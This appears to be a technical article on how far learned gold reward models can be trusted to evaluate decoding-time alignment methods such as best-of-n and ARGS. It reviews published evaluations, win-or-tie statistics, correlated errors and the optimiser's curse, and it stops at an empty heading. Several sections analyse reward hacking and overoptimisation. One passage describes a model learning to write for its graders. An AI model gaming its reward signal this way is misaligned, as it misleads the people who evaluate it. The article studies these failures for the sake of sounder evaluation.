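# How far a learned gold reward model can be trusted to judge decoding-time alignment

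## Steering a language model with a reward while it generates

Decoding-time alignment methods steer a language model's output while it generates text, without changing its weights. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token, and a decoding procedure picks one. The more common way to bring a model's answers closer to what people want is further training, usually reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which changes the weights. Decoding-time methods change the decoding procedure instead. A reward model, a second neural network that turns a prompt and a response into a single number, scores the candidates, and the procedure favours those with high scores.

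Researchers then have to check whether the steering helped. Human judges are slow and expensive, so researchers often score the outputs with another reward model, called the gold reward model. How far those scores can be trusted depends on what a reward model measures.

### How a reward model learns from pairs

The training data for a reward model are comparisons. Each item holds a prompt x, a response that an annotator chose and a response that the annotator rejected. Nobody supplies a target score. To get from choices to scores, developers usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 that also serves to rank sports teams from match results. As Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out, it assumes that every item has a hidden strength, and that the chance of one item beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

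P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)))

Training adjusts the network to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. The loss on one pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the annotator's choice. If the chosen response scores 1 point higher than the rejected one, that probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are equal, the loss is 0.69, and if the chosen response scores 1 point lower, the loss is 1.31.

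Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, show that training a reward model this way reduces to pairwise classification with the standard cross-entropy loss. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, describes it as logistic regression on reward differences. The network learns to predict which of two responses an annotator picked, and its score is a by-product of that task. The same text warns against reading the score as "an absolute measurement device".

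Each score also rests on little direct evidence. Sun and colleagues contrast reward modelling with public arenas where people vote between chatbots. In those arenas, 130 models met in more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model, whereas a response in a reward model's training set typically appears in one. Its score therefore depends on what the network learned from similar responses, and the score for a new response is entirely a prediction. These predictions disagree with human labels fairly often. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained a large reward model solely to evaluate the outputs of systems steered by smaller reward models. On held-out pairs, it matched the human label 79.5% of the time for summaries and 71.5% for helpful dialogue. Some of the mismatches are surely annotator errors, but the accuracy figures don't show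 how many.

### What a gap between two scores means

A score gap of 1 corresponds to a predicted preference of 73%. The share of annotators who actually choose the higher-scoring response has to be measured. A reward model is calibrated if annotators choose the higher-scoring response in 73% of the pairs to which it assigns a probability of 73%, and likewise for every other probability. Doubling all of a model's scores would leave the ranking within every pair unchanged, but it would turn a gap of 1 into a gap of 2 and raise the predicted share from 73% to 88%.

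Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, plotted their reward models' accuracy against the score gap between two responses. Models trained only on helpfulness comparisons followed the Bradley–Terry curve closely. Models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly under-confident, so with a score gap of 1, people preferred the higher-scoring response somewhat more often than the predicted 73% of the time. These results held for responses like those in the training data. Accuracy fell when both responses scored high, and Bai and colleagues also report worse calibration at higher scores. They suggest that this is because very good responses are rare in the data and hard to tell apart. This weakness matters for decoding-time alignment because it produces high-scoring responses.

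More recent reward models are similarly uneven. In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) measured calibration on RewardBench 2, a benchmark that gives a reward model four responses to each prompt and checks whether the correct one scores highest. More accurate models tended to be better calibrated, but this relationship was weakest for mathematics and for instructions with exact constraints. Thies and colleagues suggest that a model's confidence is a poor guide to correctness in such tasks because a small error can ruin an otherwise good answer.

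The score has no fixed zero either. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt, so adding 5 to the score of every response to one prompt and nothing to those for another would not change it. Eisenstein and colleagues write this as a constant C(x) that depends on the prompt and cancels out. A response that scores 6 on one prompt is therefore not necessarily better than a response that scores 1 on another. Comparing two decoding methods on the same prompts with the same reward model avoids this problem, because C(x) cancels again. Percentage gains, however, still depend on the constant. A rise in average reward from 2 to 2.5 is a gain of 25%, but after adding 10 to every score, the same outputs show a gain of about 4%.

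Sun and colleagues argue that none of this matters for choosing good outputs, which requires only that the scores rank them correctly. Any transformation that preserves the order will do. Comparing methods by their average score requires more. Suppose method A scores 2 on each of two prompts and method B scores 0 and 3. A has the higher average, 2 against 1.5. Squaring all the scores keeps their order but puts B ahead, 4.5 to 4. A reward model can therefore be good enough for choosing outputs and still give misleading averages. The share of prompts on which one method beats the other is a safer measure because it depends only on the order within each prompt.

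Even a perfectly fitted reward model may rank responses in a way that few people would endorse on reflection. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) cites a proof by Siththaranjan and colleagues that when preferences depend on something the model cannot observe, such as who is asking, the best-fitting scores rank responses by their average chance of winning a comparison. This ranking does not account for how much is at stake for each person. If 60% of users slightly prefer one answer and the other 40% badly need a different one, the model ranks the majority's answer higher.

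### Best-of-n

The simplest decoding-time method is best-of-n. The language model independently generates n complete responses to a prompt, a reward model scores each one, and the system returns the response with the highest score. A reward model used this way is called the proxy reward model.

In this example, n = 4 and the question is "Was 1900 a leap year?" It was not, because a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. The scores below are invented.

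| Response | Proxy score |
|---|---|
| A: "Yes." | −0.6 |
| B: "No." | 0.3 |
| C: a fluent paragraph explaining that 1900 was a leap year because 4 divides it | 2.1 |
| D: two sentences that give the rule about 400 and answer no | 1.7 |

Best-of-4 returns C, which beats D by a margin of 0.4. If the reward model is calibrated, only about 60% of annotators would prefer C to D. Best-of-n ignores the size of the margin and returns the top response whether the margin is 0.4 or 4.

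### Reward-guided search

Reward-guided search applies the reward model while a response is being generated, rather than after it is complete, as best-of-n does. In the finest-grained version, used in *ARGS* (Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, 2024), the search takes the most likely next tokens, adds a weighted reward to the language model's score for each, and continues from the token with the highest total. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, notes the computational burden of running the reward model once for every candidate token at every step.

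Working in longer pieces takes less computation. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) describes two such methods. Chunk-level beam search keeps several unfinished texts, extends each with several candidate chunks of fixed length, and retains the extensions with the highest reward. Cascade reward sampling proposes one segment at a time and accepts or rejects it using a reward threshold that changes with the length of the text. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) varies the search effort for each block, whereas earlier methods spread it evenly.

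Any of these methods can use a reward model to score a partial response. If the reward model was trained only on comparisons of complete responses, there is even less reason to trust its scores for partial responses than its scores for complete ones.

### How far selection moves the output

Steering changes the distribution of outputs, and the usual measure of the change is the KL divergence. It is the average, over outputs of the steered system, of the logarithm of how much more probable the output has become than it was under the original model. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. For best-of-n the literature uses a short formula:

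KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 16 this gives 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.84 nats. For n = 4 it gives 0.64.

The formula follows from the ranks of the responses. Let u be the share of the original model's outputs that score no higher than a given response. For a single random sample, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the best of n samples, its density is n·u^(n−1), which is also the factor by which selection multiplies that response's probability. The average of log u is then −1/n, so the average logarithm of this factor is log n − (n − 1)/n.

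The argument assumes that the same response almost never turns up twice. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that in general the formula is only an upper bound. Its counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Selection can at most double the probability of the better output, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula keeps growing with n. The paper also bounds the error by 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the most likely response. If no response to a prompt has a probability above one in a million, the formula is off by less than 0.0005 nats at n = 16. The formula is therefore safe to use for long free text but can be badly wrong for one-word answers.

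KL divergence is a limited measure of how hard a system has optimised. The best-of-n formula for it does not apply to reward-guided search, which makes a new selection at every token or segment. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) also found, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, that reinforcement learning needs far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a comparable effect, and they advise against using KL divergence to compare different methods.

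Beirami and colleagues also bound how often the best of n samples beats one fresh sample from the original model when the proxy reward model scores both. The selected response wins at most n/(n + 1) of the time, or 94% at n = 16, because the highest-scoring of 17 random samples is among the first 16 in 16 cases out of 17. Where repeated responses are rare, a proxy reward model that assigned scores at random would achieve the same 94%. A high win rate under the proxy is therefore not evidence of quality, which is why researchers want a second judge.

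### Proxy score, gold score and true quality

In this literature, "reward" can mean at least three things. The proxy score guides or selects the output. The gold score comes from another learned reward model, and researchers treat it as the truth when they measure the result. True quality is what both scores are meant to track, such as people's considered preferences or correctness.

Researchers blur the distinction between the last two. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) uses "true (or gold)" for the real and often unobservable quality of an output. Gao and colleagues define the ground truth as the output of one particular reward model with 6 billion parameters. This is legitimate in their set-up because the same model also supplied the labels used to train the proxies. Depending on the paper, then, "gold reward" can mean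 either a quality nobody can compute or the output of a fallible model.

The leap-year example shows why the difference matters. Suppose a gold reward model gives the four responses −0.9, 0.5, 1.8 and 1.5, an average of about 0.73. Best-of-4 raises the gold score to 1.8 by returning C, but C is wrong, even though half of the original responses were correct.

Reward models make mistakes of this kind. Bai and colleagues tested theirs on a question about how American presidential elections work. One response admitted to not knowing the answer and suggested a web search. The second was detailed and confident but wrong in places, such as giving the number of electors as 270 when there are 538. Their reward models gave the second a much higher score. People wrote both responses, and Bai and colleagues point out that the second was probably unlike anything in the training data, so the case is weak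 evidence of how often such errors occur in ordinary use.

### Overoptimisation

As selection on a proxy reward gets stronger, true quality can peak and then fall while the proxy score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues named this overoptimisation and measured it using a reward model as the ground truth. Khalaf and colleagues call it inference-time reward hacking and define it formally. Let θ be the setting that controls selection strength, such as n in best-of-n, and let f(θ) be the expected true reward. Assume that raising θ raises both the expected proxy reward and the KL divergence. Hacking occurs if there is a value θ† such that f(θ) < f(θ†) for every θ above θ†.

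They call the largest such θ† the hacking threshold. Taken literally, this definition does not quite work on a curve that rises to one peak and then falls for good, because every setting beyond the peak also meets the condition and so there is no largest one. The smallest such θ† matches how they use the term elsewhere, for the setting at which true reward is highest. For example, if a system's true quality is 50, 56, 60, 61, 59 and 55 at n = 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, the threshold is 8.

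Khalaf and colleagues also prove that for best-of-n, under certain regularity conditions, true reward changes direction at most once as n increases. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The theorem's title, "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", overstates the result, since steady improvement is possible. Which pattern a given system follows depends on how its proxy score relates to true quality, which has to be determined from data.

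The definition requires the true reward, but an experimenter often has only the gold score. If the two are on a common scale, the gold score can be treated as the true reward plus an error. The change in average true reward is then the change in the average gold score minus the change in the average error. If steering raises the gold score by 0.5 and the error by 0.2 on average, the true reward rises by 0.3. If the error instead rises by 0.7, the true reward falls by 0.2, even though the gold score still rises by 0.5. What a rising gold score implies about the true reward therefore depends on whether selection by the proxy also favours responses that the gold reward model overrates.

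## Which model marks the results in published work

A rising gold score means little unless the reader knows which model produced it. In papers on decoding-time alignment, the model that scores the output may be the same one that steered decoding, a different public reward model, or a general language model such as GPT-4.

### The guiding model marks its own output

ARGS, the token-by-token search from 2024, is the standard early case. Khanov and colleagues give each candidate token v the score

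s(v) = LM(v | x) + w · r(x, v)

Here x is the prompt plus the text so far, LM is the language model's score for the candidate token v, r is the reward model's score for the text with v added, and w is the weight on the reward. When w = 0, the rule reduces to greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token.

"ARGS: Alignment as Reward-Guided Search" reports a main experiment that steered LLaMA-7B, a 2023 language model, on prompts from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. The average reward was 19.56% above greedy decoding. (The averages in the paper's full table, 5.73 for greedy decoding and 6.87 for ARGS, give 19.9%.) The paper states that the same reward model guided the search and scored the results. That model was also used to set the reward weight w to 1.5 and the number of candidate tokens per step to 10, the values that gave the highest average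 reward on validation prompts.

Such a score is still useful for checking whether a token-level search finds text that the reward model scores highly. The search can fail at this because the reward model has to judge unfinished text, and the best next token need not lead to the best complete response. Khanov and colleagues found that average reward rose with w up to a point and then fell, so raising w helped the search only up to that point. These scores don't show whether a reader would prefer the text. One of their sample answers, about winter gloves, has six sentences in a row that begin "They are also very".

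Later papers also scored outputs with the guiding model, though some added other measures. *Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) presents SEA, a method that adjusts a whole response step by step in the direction that raises its reward. The paper reports average reward from the guiding model alongside results from judges not used in the steering, and the two sets of results often conflict.

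On AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, a separate classifier counted the harmful responses. With a 1-billion-parameter LLaMA model, best-of-64 had a higher average reward than ARGS (−7.16 against −8.76), but the classifier flagged 43.85% of the best-of-64 responses and only 25.96% of those from ARGS. Best-of-64 also had both the higher reward and more flagged responses with a 3-billion-parameter model and, narrowly, with an 8-billion-parameter one. In all three models, doubling n from 32 to 64 raised the reward without lowering the share of flagged responses. Anyone who used the reward to choose the safer method would therefore have picked the one with more flagged responses. ARGS was not necessarily better overall, though, because the classifier is also a learned model and may pass a garbled answer as harmless.

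Yuan and colleagues also checked final answers on 200 problems from each of two mathematics benchmarks. Going from best-of-8 to best-of-64 raised the average reward by 3.0 points on GSM8K (grade-school problems) and by 2.6 on MATH (competition problems). Accuracy rose from 42.5% to 57% on GSM8K but fell from 19.5% to 16% on MATH. The drop on MATH is seven problems and could be chance, but accuracy there did not improve despite a gain in self-marked reward similar to that on GSM8K.

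One reason for self-marking may be that a second reward model costs money. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), a paper on making best-of-n more cautious, argues that organisations typically train only one reward model per domain. This justifies self-marking less well in academic work on public benchmarks, where several reward models are free to download.

### Wins, ties and the number that is missing

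Khanov and colleagues also used GPT-4 as a judge. For 300 randomly chosen prompts, it rated the ARGS response and a competing response from 1 to 10, with the two shown in random order. ARGS won or tied 64.33% of the time against greedy decoding.

It is easy to read this as "GPT-4 preferred ARGS in 64% of cases", which would be a win rate. A win-or-tie rate also credits the method with every draw. In counts, ARGS won or tied on 193 prompts and lost on 107, and what that means depends on how many of the 193 were ties:

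| Ties | ARGS wins | ARGS losses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 193 | 107 |
| 50 | 143 | 107 |
| 86 | 107 | 107 |
| 120 | 73 | 107 |

If a method wins or ties a share p of its comparisons, it wins more often than it loses only if ties make up less than 2p − 1 of them. For ARGS against greedy decoding, that limit is 28.7%. Two equally good systems that tie 30% of the time would each have a win-or-tie rate of 65%. That many ties is quite possible when the judge gives marks out of ten, and Khanov and colleagues report only the combined figure. The limit is much lower for their comparison with top-k sampling, an ordinary method that picks at random among the most likely tokens. ARGS won or tied 54.33% of the time there, so with 26 ties in 300 it would have lost as many comparisons as it won.

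ARGS's share of losses does not depend on the ties, and by that measure GPT-4's ratings rank the four ordinary decoding methods differently from the reward model. Greedy decoding, the method used in the headline comparison, had the highest average reward of the four, 5.73 against 5.48 for top-k sampling. In GPT-4's ratings, however, it beat ARGS outright on only 36% of prompts, the lowest share of the four, while top-k sampling did so on 46%.

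Counting each tie as half a win mostly avoids this problem, because two equal systems then score 50% however often they tie. A method that always returned the same response as its rival would score 50% by this count, but 100% as a win-or-tie rate.

### Another public reward model serves as gold

A theoretical paper can assume a true reward, as *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) does, but an experiment needs a reward that can be computed. Experimenters commonly use a reward model from other developers.

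In *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment*, Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2024) used a learned gold reward model to test a variant of best-of-n. Their method adds a bonus to each candidate's proxy score, equal to a weight β times the candidate's average similarity to the others. An unusual response therefore needs a higher proxy score to win, which should protect against anomalous scores. The proxies were three public reward models, SHP-Large, SHP-XL and OASST. They chose Eurus as the gold reward model because it was openly available and among the most accurate at the time, and they repeated the tests with other gold models.

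The reported rank correlations between the three proxies and Eurus, the gold model, were 0.32, 0.39 and 0.40, where 1 means the same order of responses and 0 means no relation. A self-marked evaluation cannot measure this agreement. When it is this weak, selecting responses by their proxy score can easily raise that score without raising the gold score.

Before Jinnai and colleagues published their final version in April 2025, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment*, had extended the comparison to five proxies, again with Eurus as gold. They generated 128 responses per prompt and counted ties as half a win. By a proxy's own score, the best of 128 responses beats a fresh one about 99% of the time. Eurus gave much more varied results, which follow from subtracting the win rates of random sampling from 100:

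| Proxy | General instructions: correlation with Eurus | General instructions: best-of-128 beats a random response | Harmlessness: correlation with Eurus | Harmlessness: best-of-128 beats a random response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP-Large | 0.29 | 69.7% | 0.09 | 47.3% |
| SHP-XL | 0.35 | 70.6% | 0.14 | 53.7% |
| PairRM | 0.33 | 72.9% | 0.36 | 72.0% |
| OASST | 0.39 | 79.5% | 0.37 | 73.3% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 0.62 | 97.0% | 0.60 | 92.9% |

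This design can catch failures like SHP-Large's on harmlessness. When SHP-Large was used to select the best of 128 responses, Eurus scored the selection slightly lower than a response taken at random. The scores alone do not show which model was wrong, but SHP-Large is the more likely one, because it was trained on votes on Reddit answers and not on judgements of harm.

High agreement is harder to interpret. A 97% win rate could mean that RM-Mistral-7B is the best of the five proxies, or that it scores responses similarly to Eurus for reasons unrelated to quality.

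The gains from regularisation were mostly small. On general instructions, Jinnai and colleagues' method won between 49.0% and 50.7% of comparisons with plain best-of-n, depending on the proxy. Its highest win rate, 62.2%, came on harmlessness prompts with SHP-Large as the proxy. Picking the most typical response without using the proxy won 57.4% against the same baseline, so much of the benefit came from relying less on a bad proxy.

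A simpler method in the same paper subtracts β divided by the response's length from the proxy score. Longer responses lose less, so the method favours length. When scored by Eurus, it matched or beat plain best-of-n in 14 of 15 combinations of proxy and dataset, though usually by under three points. The longer answers may have been better, or Eurus may overrate long answers, and checking with another reward model that does the same would not show which.

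Ichihara and colleagues presumably also used Eurus to choose the best β for each method. They can't have used the proxy's score, because plain best-of-n returns the candidate with the highest proxy score, and no method choosing from the same candidates can beat that. They tuned β on separate prompts, which guards against fitting the test set. But if Eurus helped tune the methods, it is no longer a held-out judge, and any quirk of Eurus would have influenced both the tuning and the final marks.

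### GPT-4 as evidence against reward hacking

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, make a stronger claim for an LLM judge. They treat alignment as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits first and the other responds. The first player chooses the reward used in decoding, and the language model responds by shifting away from its usual output. They prove that if rewards must lie between 0 and a bound B, the best choice is to give B to every response above a threshold that depends on the prompt and 0 to every response below it. In practice they replace the sharp step with a smooth curve.

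The guiding model again computes the average reward in their main table. With Qwen3-8B on HH-RLHF prompts, the average was 2.76 without steering, 3.23 with plain ARGS and 3.33 with the shaped reward. To monitor reward hacking, they had GPT-4 compare 300 pairs of responses in each setting. The new method won or tied 66.8% of the time on average against the plain methods, and 69.6% and 66.7% against two simpler ways of rescaling the reward. They conclude that the improvements "are not driven by reward hacking".

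The figures do not support that conclusion because they are again win-or-tie rates, a problem that has little to do with how good a judge GPT-4 is. At 66.8%, the shaped method won more comparisons than it lost only if fewer than 34% were ties. In the weakest setting, at 59.3%, fewer than 19% would have to be ties.

The choice of opponents matters more, because all three were steered by the same reward model and the unsteered model was not among them. In the Qwen example, plain ARGS had already produced 0.47 of the 0.57-point gain over no steering, so GPT-4's comparison with ARGS covered only the remaining 0.10. If ARGS had raised its score by exploiting the reward model, a method that beat ARGS could still be worse than no steering.

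An appendix to the same paper shows that this can happen. Wang and colleagues ran plain ARGS at four reward strengths and had GPT-4 compare the results with unsteered responses. As the strength increased, the average reward rose but the win-or-tie rate fell below 40%, which means GPT-4 preferred the unsteered response in more than 60% of comparisons. Capping the reward for each token gave lower reward scores but better GPT-4 results at the higher strengths.

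They did account for this in the main experiments. They increased the plain method's strength only to the point just before hacking or outright degeneration began, and used the same strength for every method. They saw no hacking at the lowest strength in the appendix. So the main results may well be sound. But they define hacking as a rising reward with a falling GPT-4 win-or-tie rate, so GPT-4's judgements influenced the choice of strength, and GPT-4 was not a held-out judge either. The direct test would compare the shaped method with the unsteered model and report wins, ties and losses separately.

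Another appendix has better evidence. There, one reward model guides the search and another marks the output:

| Guide | Marker | Plain method | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama | Skywork-Qwen | 3.20 | 3.40 |
| UltraRM-13B | Skywork-Llama | −0.97 | −0.66 |
| Skywork-Qwen | UltraRM-13B | −4.58 | −4.52 |

The shaped method stays ahead in all three, so its advantage is not specific to one reward model. The size of the advantage is hard to judge, because each reward model has its own scale and the table again has no unsteered baseline.

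Wang and colleagues also measured how much these models disagree by using each to rank ten unsteered responses to each of 300 prompts. UltraRM-13B and Skywork-Qwen ordered 40.3% of response pairs differently, compared with 50% expected for unrelated rankings. They agreed on the best response for 19.7% of prompts, compared with 10% expected by chance. UltraRM-13B and Skywork-Llama agreed on the best response for 35.7%. With differences this large, the choice of gold model can determine how big a gain looks, and readers can't check for this when a paper reports only one gold model.

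### The designs side by side

Some experiments don't need a learned judge. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) applies best-of-n to models that control robots. A learned verifier scores the candidates, but the experiment measures success by whether the robot completes the task safely. As n grew, selection increasingly favoured candidates whose predicted scores were too high. The experimenters could establish this by comparing the predictions with actual outcomes, which most chatbot requests don't have.

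The table sets out the main evaluations in ARGS and five later papers. None of them relied on human raters for its main results.

| Work | What guides or selects | What marks the result | Overlap | People asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khanov and colleagues | Reward model trained on HH-RLHF | The same model; GPT-4 | Complete for average reward | No |
| Jinnai and colleagues | SHP-Large, SHP-XL or OASST | Eurus | Separate models | No |
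| Ichihara and colleagues | The same three, PairRM or RM-Mistral-7B | Eurus | Separate models; Eurus probably also chose β | No |
| Yuan and colleagues | A reward model based on LLaMA 3.2 | The same model; harm classifier; truthfulness judges; exact answers | Complete for average reward; reward model and language models all from the LLaMA 3 family | No |
| Wang and colleagues | Skywork-Qwen or Skywork-Llama | The same model; GPT-4 | Complete for average reward; GPT-4 helped set the strength; each reward model shares a family with the model it steers | No |
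| *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* | Learned verifier | Safe completion of the task | None in the outcome measure | No |

Khanov and colleagues justify using GPT-4 in place of people by citing earlier work in which it agreed with human evaluations over 80% of the time. That figure is an average over the responses in the earlier study. Steering searches for responses that another learned model scores highly, which changes the responses GPT-4 is given to judge, so the agreement rate has to be measured again on the steered output.

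## Why selecting on a score inflates it, and when a second model inherits the inflation

When a reward model picks the highest-scoring of sixteen responses, the winner is usually both better than average and overrated, because quality and errors in a response's favor both raise its score. The winner's score is therefore too high on average, even if the reward model does not overrate responses in general. A gold reward model corrects this only if it does not overrate the same responses.

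### How much of the proxy's gain is real

Take one prompt and all the responses that the language model might give to it. Measure every quantity as a distance from its average over those responses, so that a random response scores 0 on average. The proxy score is then

p = q + e₁

where q is true quality and e₁ is the proxy's error. Assume for now that q and e₁ are independent and that both follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution. The variance of p is then Var(q) + Var(e₁), and its square root is the standard deviation, sd(p).

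Best-of-n draws n values of p and keeps the largest. Let m(n) be the average of the largest of n draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It is 0 for a single draw, and Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give 1.03 for four draws and 1.77 for sixteen. Selection therefore raises the proxy score by

gain in p = sd(p) · m(n)

How good is a response with a given proxy score likely to be? For normal variables, the average of q among responses with score p is p times Cov(q, p)/Var(p), where the covariance Cov measures how far two quantities vary together. Because e₁ is independent of q, Cov(q, p) equals Var(q). Multiplying the gain in p by Var(q)/Var(p) gives

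gain in q = Var(q)/sd(p) · m(n)

If quality and error both have a variance of 1, responses that score 2.5 average 1.25 in quality and 1.25 in error. Gao and colleagues derive the same split, with a gold reward model's score in place of quality.

### How much of the error the gold score repeats

Write the gold score as g = q + e₂, where e₂ is the gold model's error, also normal and independent of q. Let r be the correlation between the two errors, so that Cov(e₁, e₂) = r · sd(e₁) · sd(e₂). The gold model took no part in the selection, so its score rises only to the extent that it varies together with p. That covariance is Var(q) + Cov(e₁, e₂), and the same steps as before give

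gain in g = (Var(q) + Cov(e₁, e₂))/sd(p) · m(n)

Dividing this by the gain in q shows that the gold score overstates the true gain by a factor of 1 + Cov(e₁, e₂)/Var(q). With all three variances equal to 1 and n = 16, the gains are:

| Error correlation r | Gain in proxy score | Gain in gold score | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 2.50 | 1.87 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 1.25 |

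The bottom row describes self-marking, where the gold model and the proxy make identical errors. In the top row, the gold model is as noisy as the proxy, but the estimated gain is still right on average, and the noise only makes it less precise. With one selected response per prompt, an error with a standard deviation of 1 adds about 0.06 to the standard error of the average over 300 prompts, and about 0.006 over 30,000. More prompts do not reduce the overstatement of 0.62 at r = 0.5, and a confidence interval calculated over prompts does not account for it.

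The result for r = 0 doesn't depend on normal distributions, because selecting on p cannot favour responses with a high e₂ if e₂ is independent of both q and e₁. But there is no obvious reason to expect reward models trained on similar data to make independent errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that LLM judges inflate the accuracy of weaker models by accepting wrong answers that the judge and the model agree on.

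In this model, the overstatement factor does not depend on n, so a gold score inflated by shared error still correctly ranks best-of-16 above best-of-4 when both use the same proxy. The ranking can be wrong when the proxies differ. Suppose proxy A has an error variance of 1 and its errors correlate at 0.8 with the gold model's, while proxy B has an error variance of 0.5 and shares no error with the gold model. At n = 16, A raises true quality by 1.25 and B by 1.44, but the gold score rises by 2.25 with A and 1.44 with B, so selecting the proxy by gold score would give A, the worse one.

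Collecting more proxy and gold scores improves the estimate of the sum Var(q) + Cov(e₁, e₂), but doesn't show how much each term contributes. A sum of 1.5 could come from a quality variance of 1 and an error covariance of 0.5, or from a quality variance of 1.5 and no shared error. If both scores have a variance of 2, they correlate at 0.75 and best-of-16 raises the gold score by 1.87 in both cases, but the true gain is 1.25 with the shared error and 1.87 without it. Distinguishing the two cases requires information about quality from outside the two models, such as human labels or exact answers.

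### The optimiser's curse

Decision analysts described this kind of inflation long before anyone selected chatbot responses by a proxy's score. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) show that when someone estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate, that option will on average turn out worse than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. They called this the optimiser's curse.

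If the options are equally good and the estimation errors are normal and independent, the average disappointment is m(n) standard deviations of the estimates, where m(n) is the expected maximum of n standard normal draws. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces Smith and Winkler's figures of 0.85 for three options, 1.03 for four and 1.54 for ten. Real differences between the options reduce the disappointment, though less than Smith and Winkler's 2006 article said. For three options spaced one standard deviation apart, Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected the expected disappointment from 0.22 to 0.54.

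The proof doesn't assume normal distributions. Let s be the option with the highest estimate and b the option that is truly best. The estimate for s is at least as high as the estimate for b, and the true value of s is no higher than that of b, so s is overestimated by at least as much as b. Since b was fixed before anyone made an estimate, its overestimate averages zero, and the average overestimate of s therefore can't be below zero.

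Smith and Winkler's Bayesian remedy combines each estimate with what was known about the options beforehand, which pulls high estimates down. In the example with equal variances, this halves the proxy score, so the reported gain of 2.50 becomes the correct 1.25. But best-of-n still returns the same response, because halving every score leaves their order unchanged. The correction also requires Var(q), which cannot be determined from the scores alone.

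Hu and Tang measured this inflation in systems that improve their own instructions. A language model repeatedly rewrote its instruction, tested each rewrite on a small set of questions and kept it if it scored better. With 16 questions, reused in every round, the final score exceeded accuracy on held-out questions by 13 to 20 percentage points. With 256 questions, the excess was 1 to 5 points. Scoring the starting and final instructions on 64 questions not used in selection removed the bias on average, but single estimates were still off by about 6 points.

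That corresponds to r = 0 in the table above, where the bias disappears but the noise remains. New questions removed the bias because the original error depended on which questions happened to be in the set, and the error on a new set is independent of it. A reward model's errors come mostly from what it learned in training, so testing on new prompts does not make them independent of the errors of another reward model that learned the same thing.

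### Goodhart's law and falling quality

In the normal model, true quality never falls as n grows, because the gain in q is m(n) times a positive number. But the gold score did fall in Gao and colleagues' overoptimisation experiments, so, as they point out, the normal model can't be the full explanation. Either the errors have a different distribution or something else is going wrong.

Such failures are examples of Goodhart's law, usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises Manheim and Garrabrant's classification of four mechanisms behind the law. Three of them matter most for reward models.

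Regressional Goodhart is the case derived above. The proxy correlates imperfectly with the goal, so selection favours error as well as quality. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. The tallest candidate is probably a better player than a random one, but probably not the best of the group.

In extremal Goodhart, selection pushes outputs beyond the range where the proxy and the goal were related. Gao and colleagues illustrate this with length. If longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may learn to reward length without limit. Suppose the training answers ran up to 250 words and readers start to lose patience at 400. Best-of-4 may reach only 300 words, which improves the answer. A stronger search that reaches 900 words raises the proxy score further but makes the answer worse. Gao and colleagues expect this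 to be the main cause of the falls they measured.

A gold model trained on the same range of lengths as the proxy may extrapolate in the same way. Its errors could then be almost unrelated to the proxy's on ordinary answers but closely related on very long ones, so a value of r measured before steering would be too low for the steered output.

Adversarial Goodhart requires someone or something that aims at the proxy. Best-of-n with an unchanged language model can stumble on a response that exploits the reward model, but the language model did not write it for that purpose. A model that had learned to write for its graders would produce such responses far more often, and selection would then concentrate them further. Gao and colleagues did not expect to see this in 2022, since they considered their models too weak for it, and they warn that their measured trends might not hold for stronger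 ones. (The fourth mechanism, causal Goodhart, covers features that accompany quality without producing it, such as length when informative answers happen to be long.)

### Errors with heavy tails

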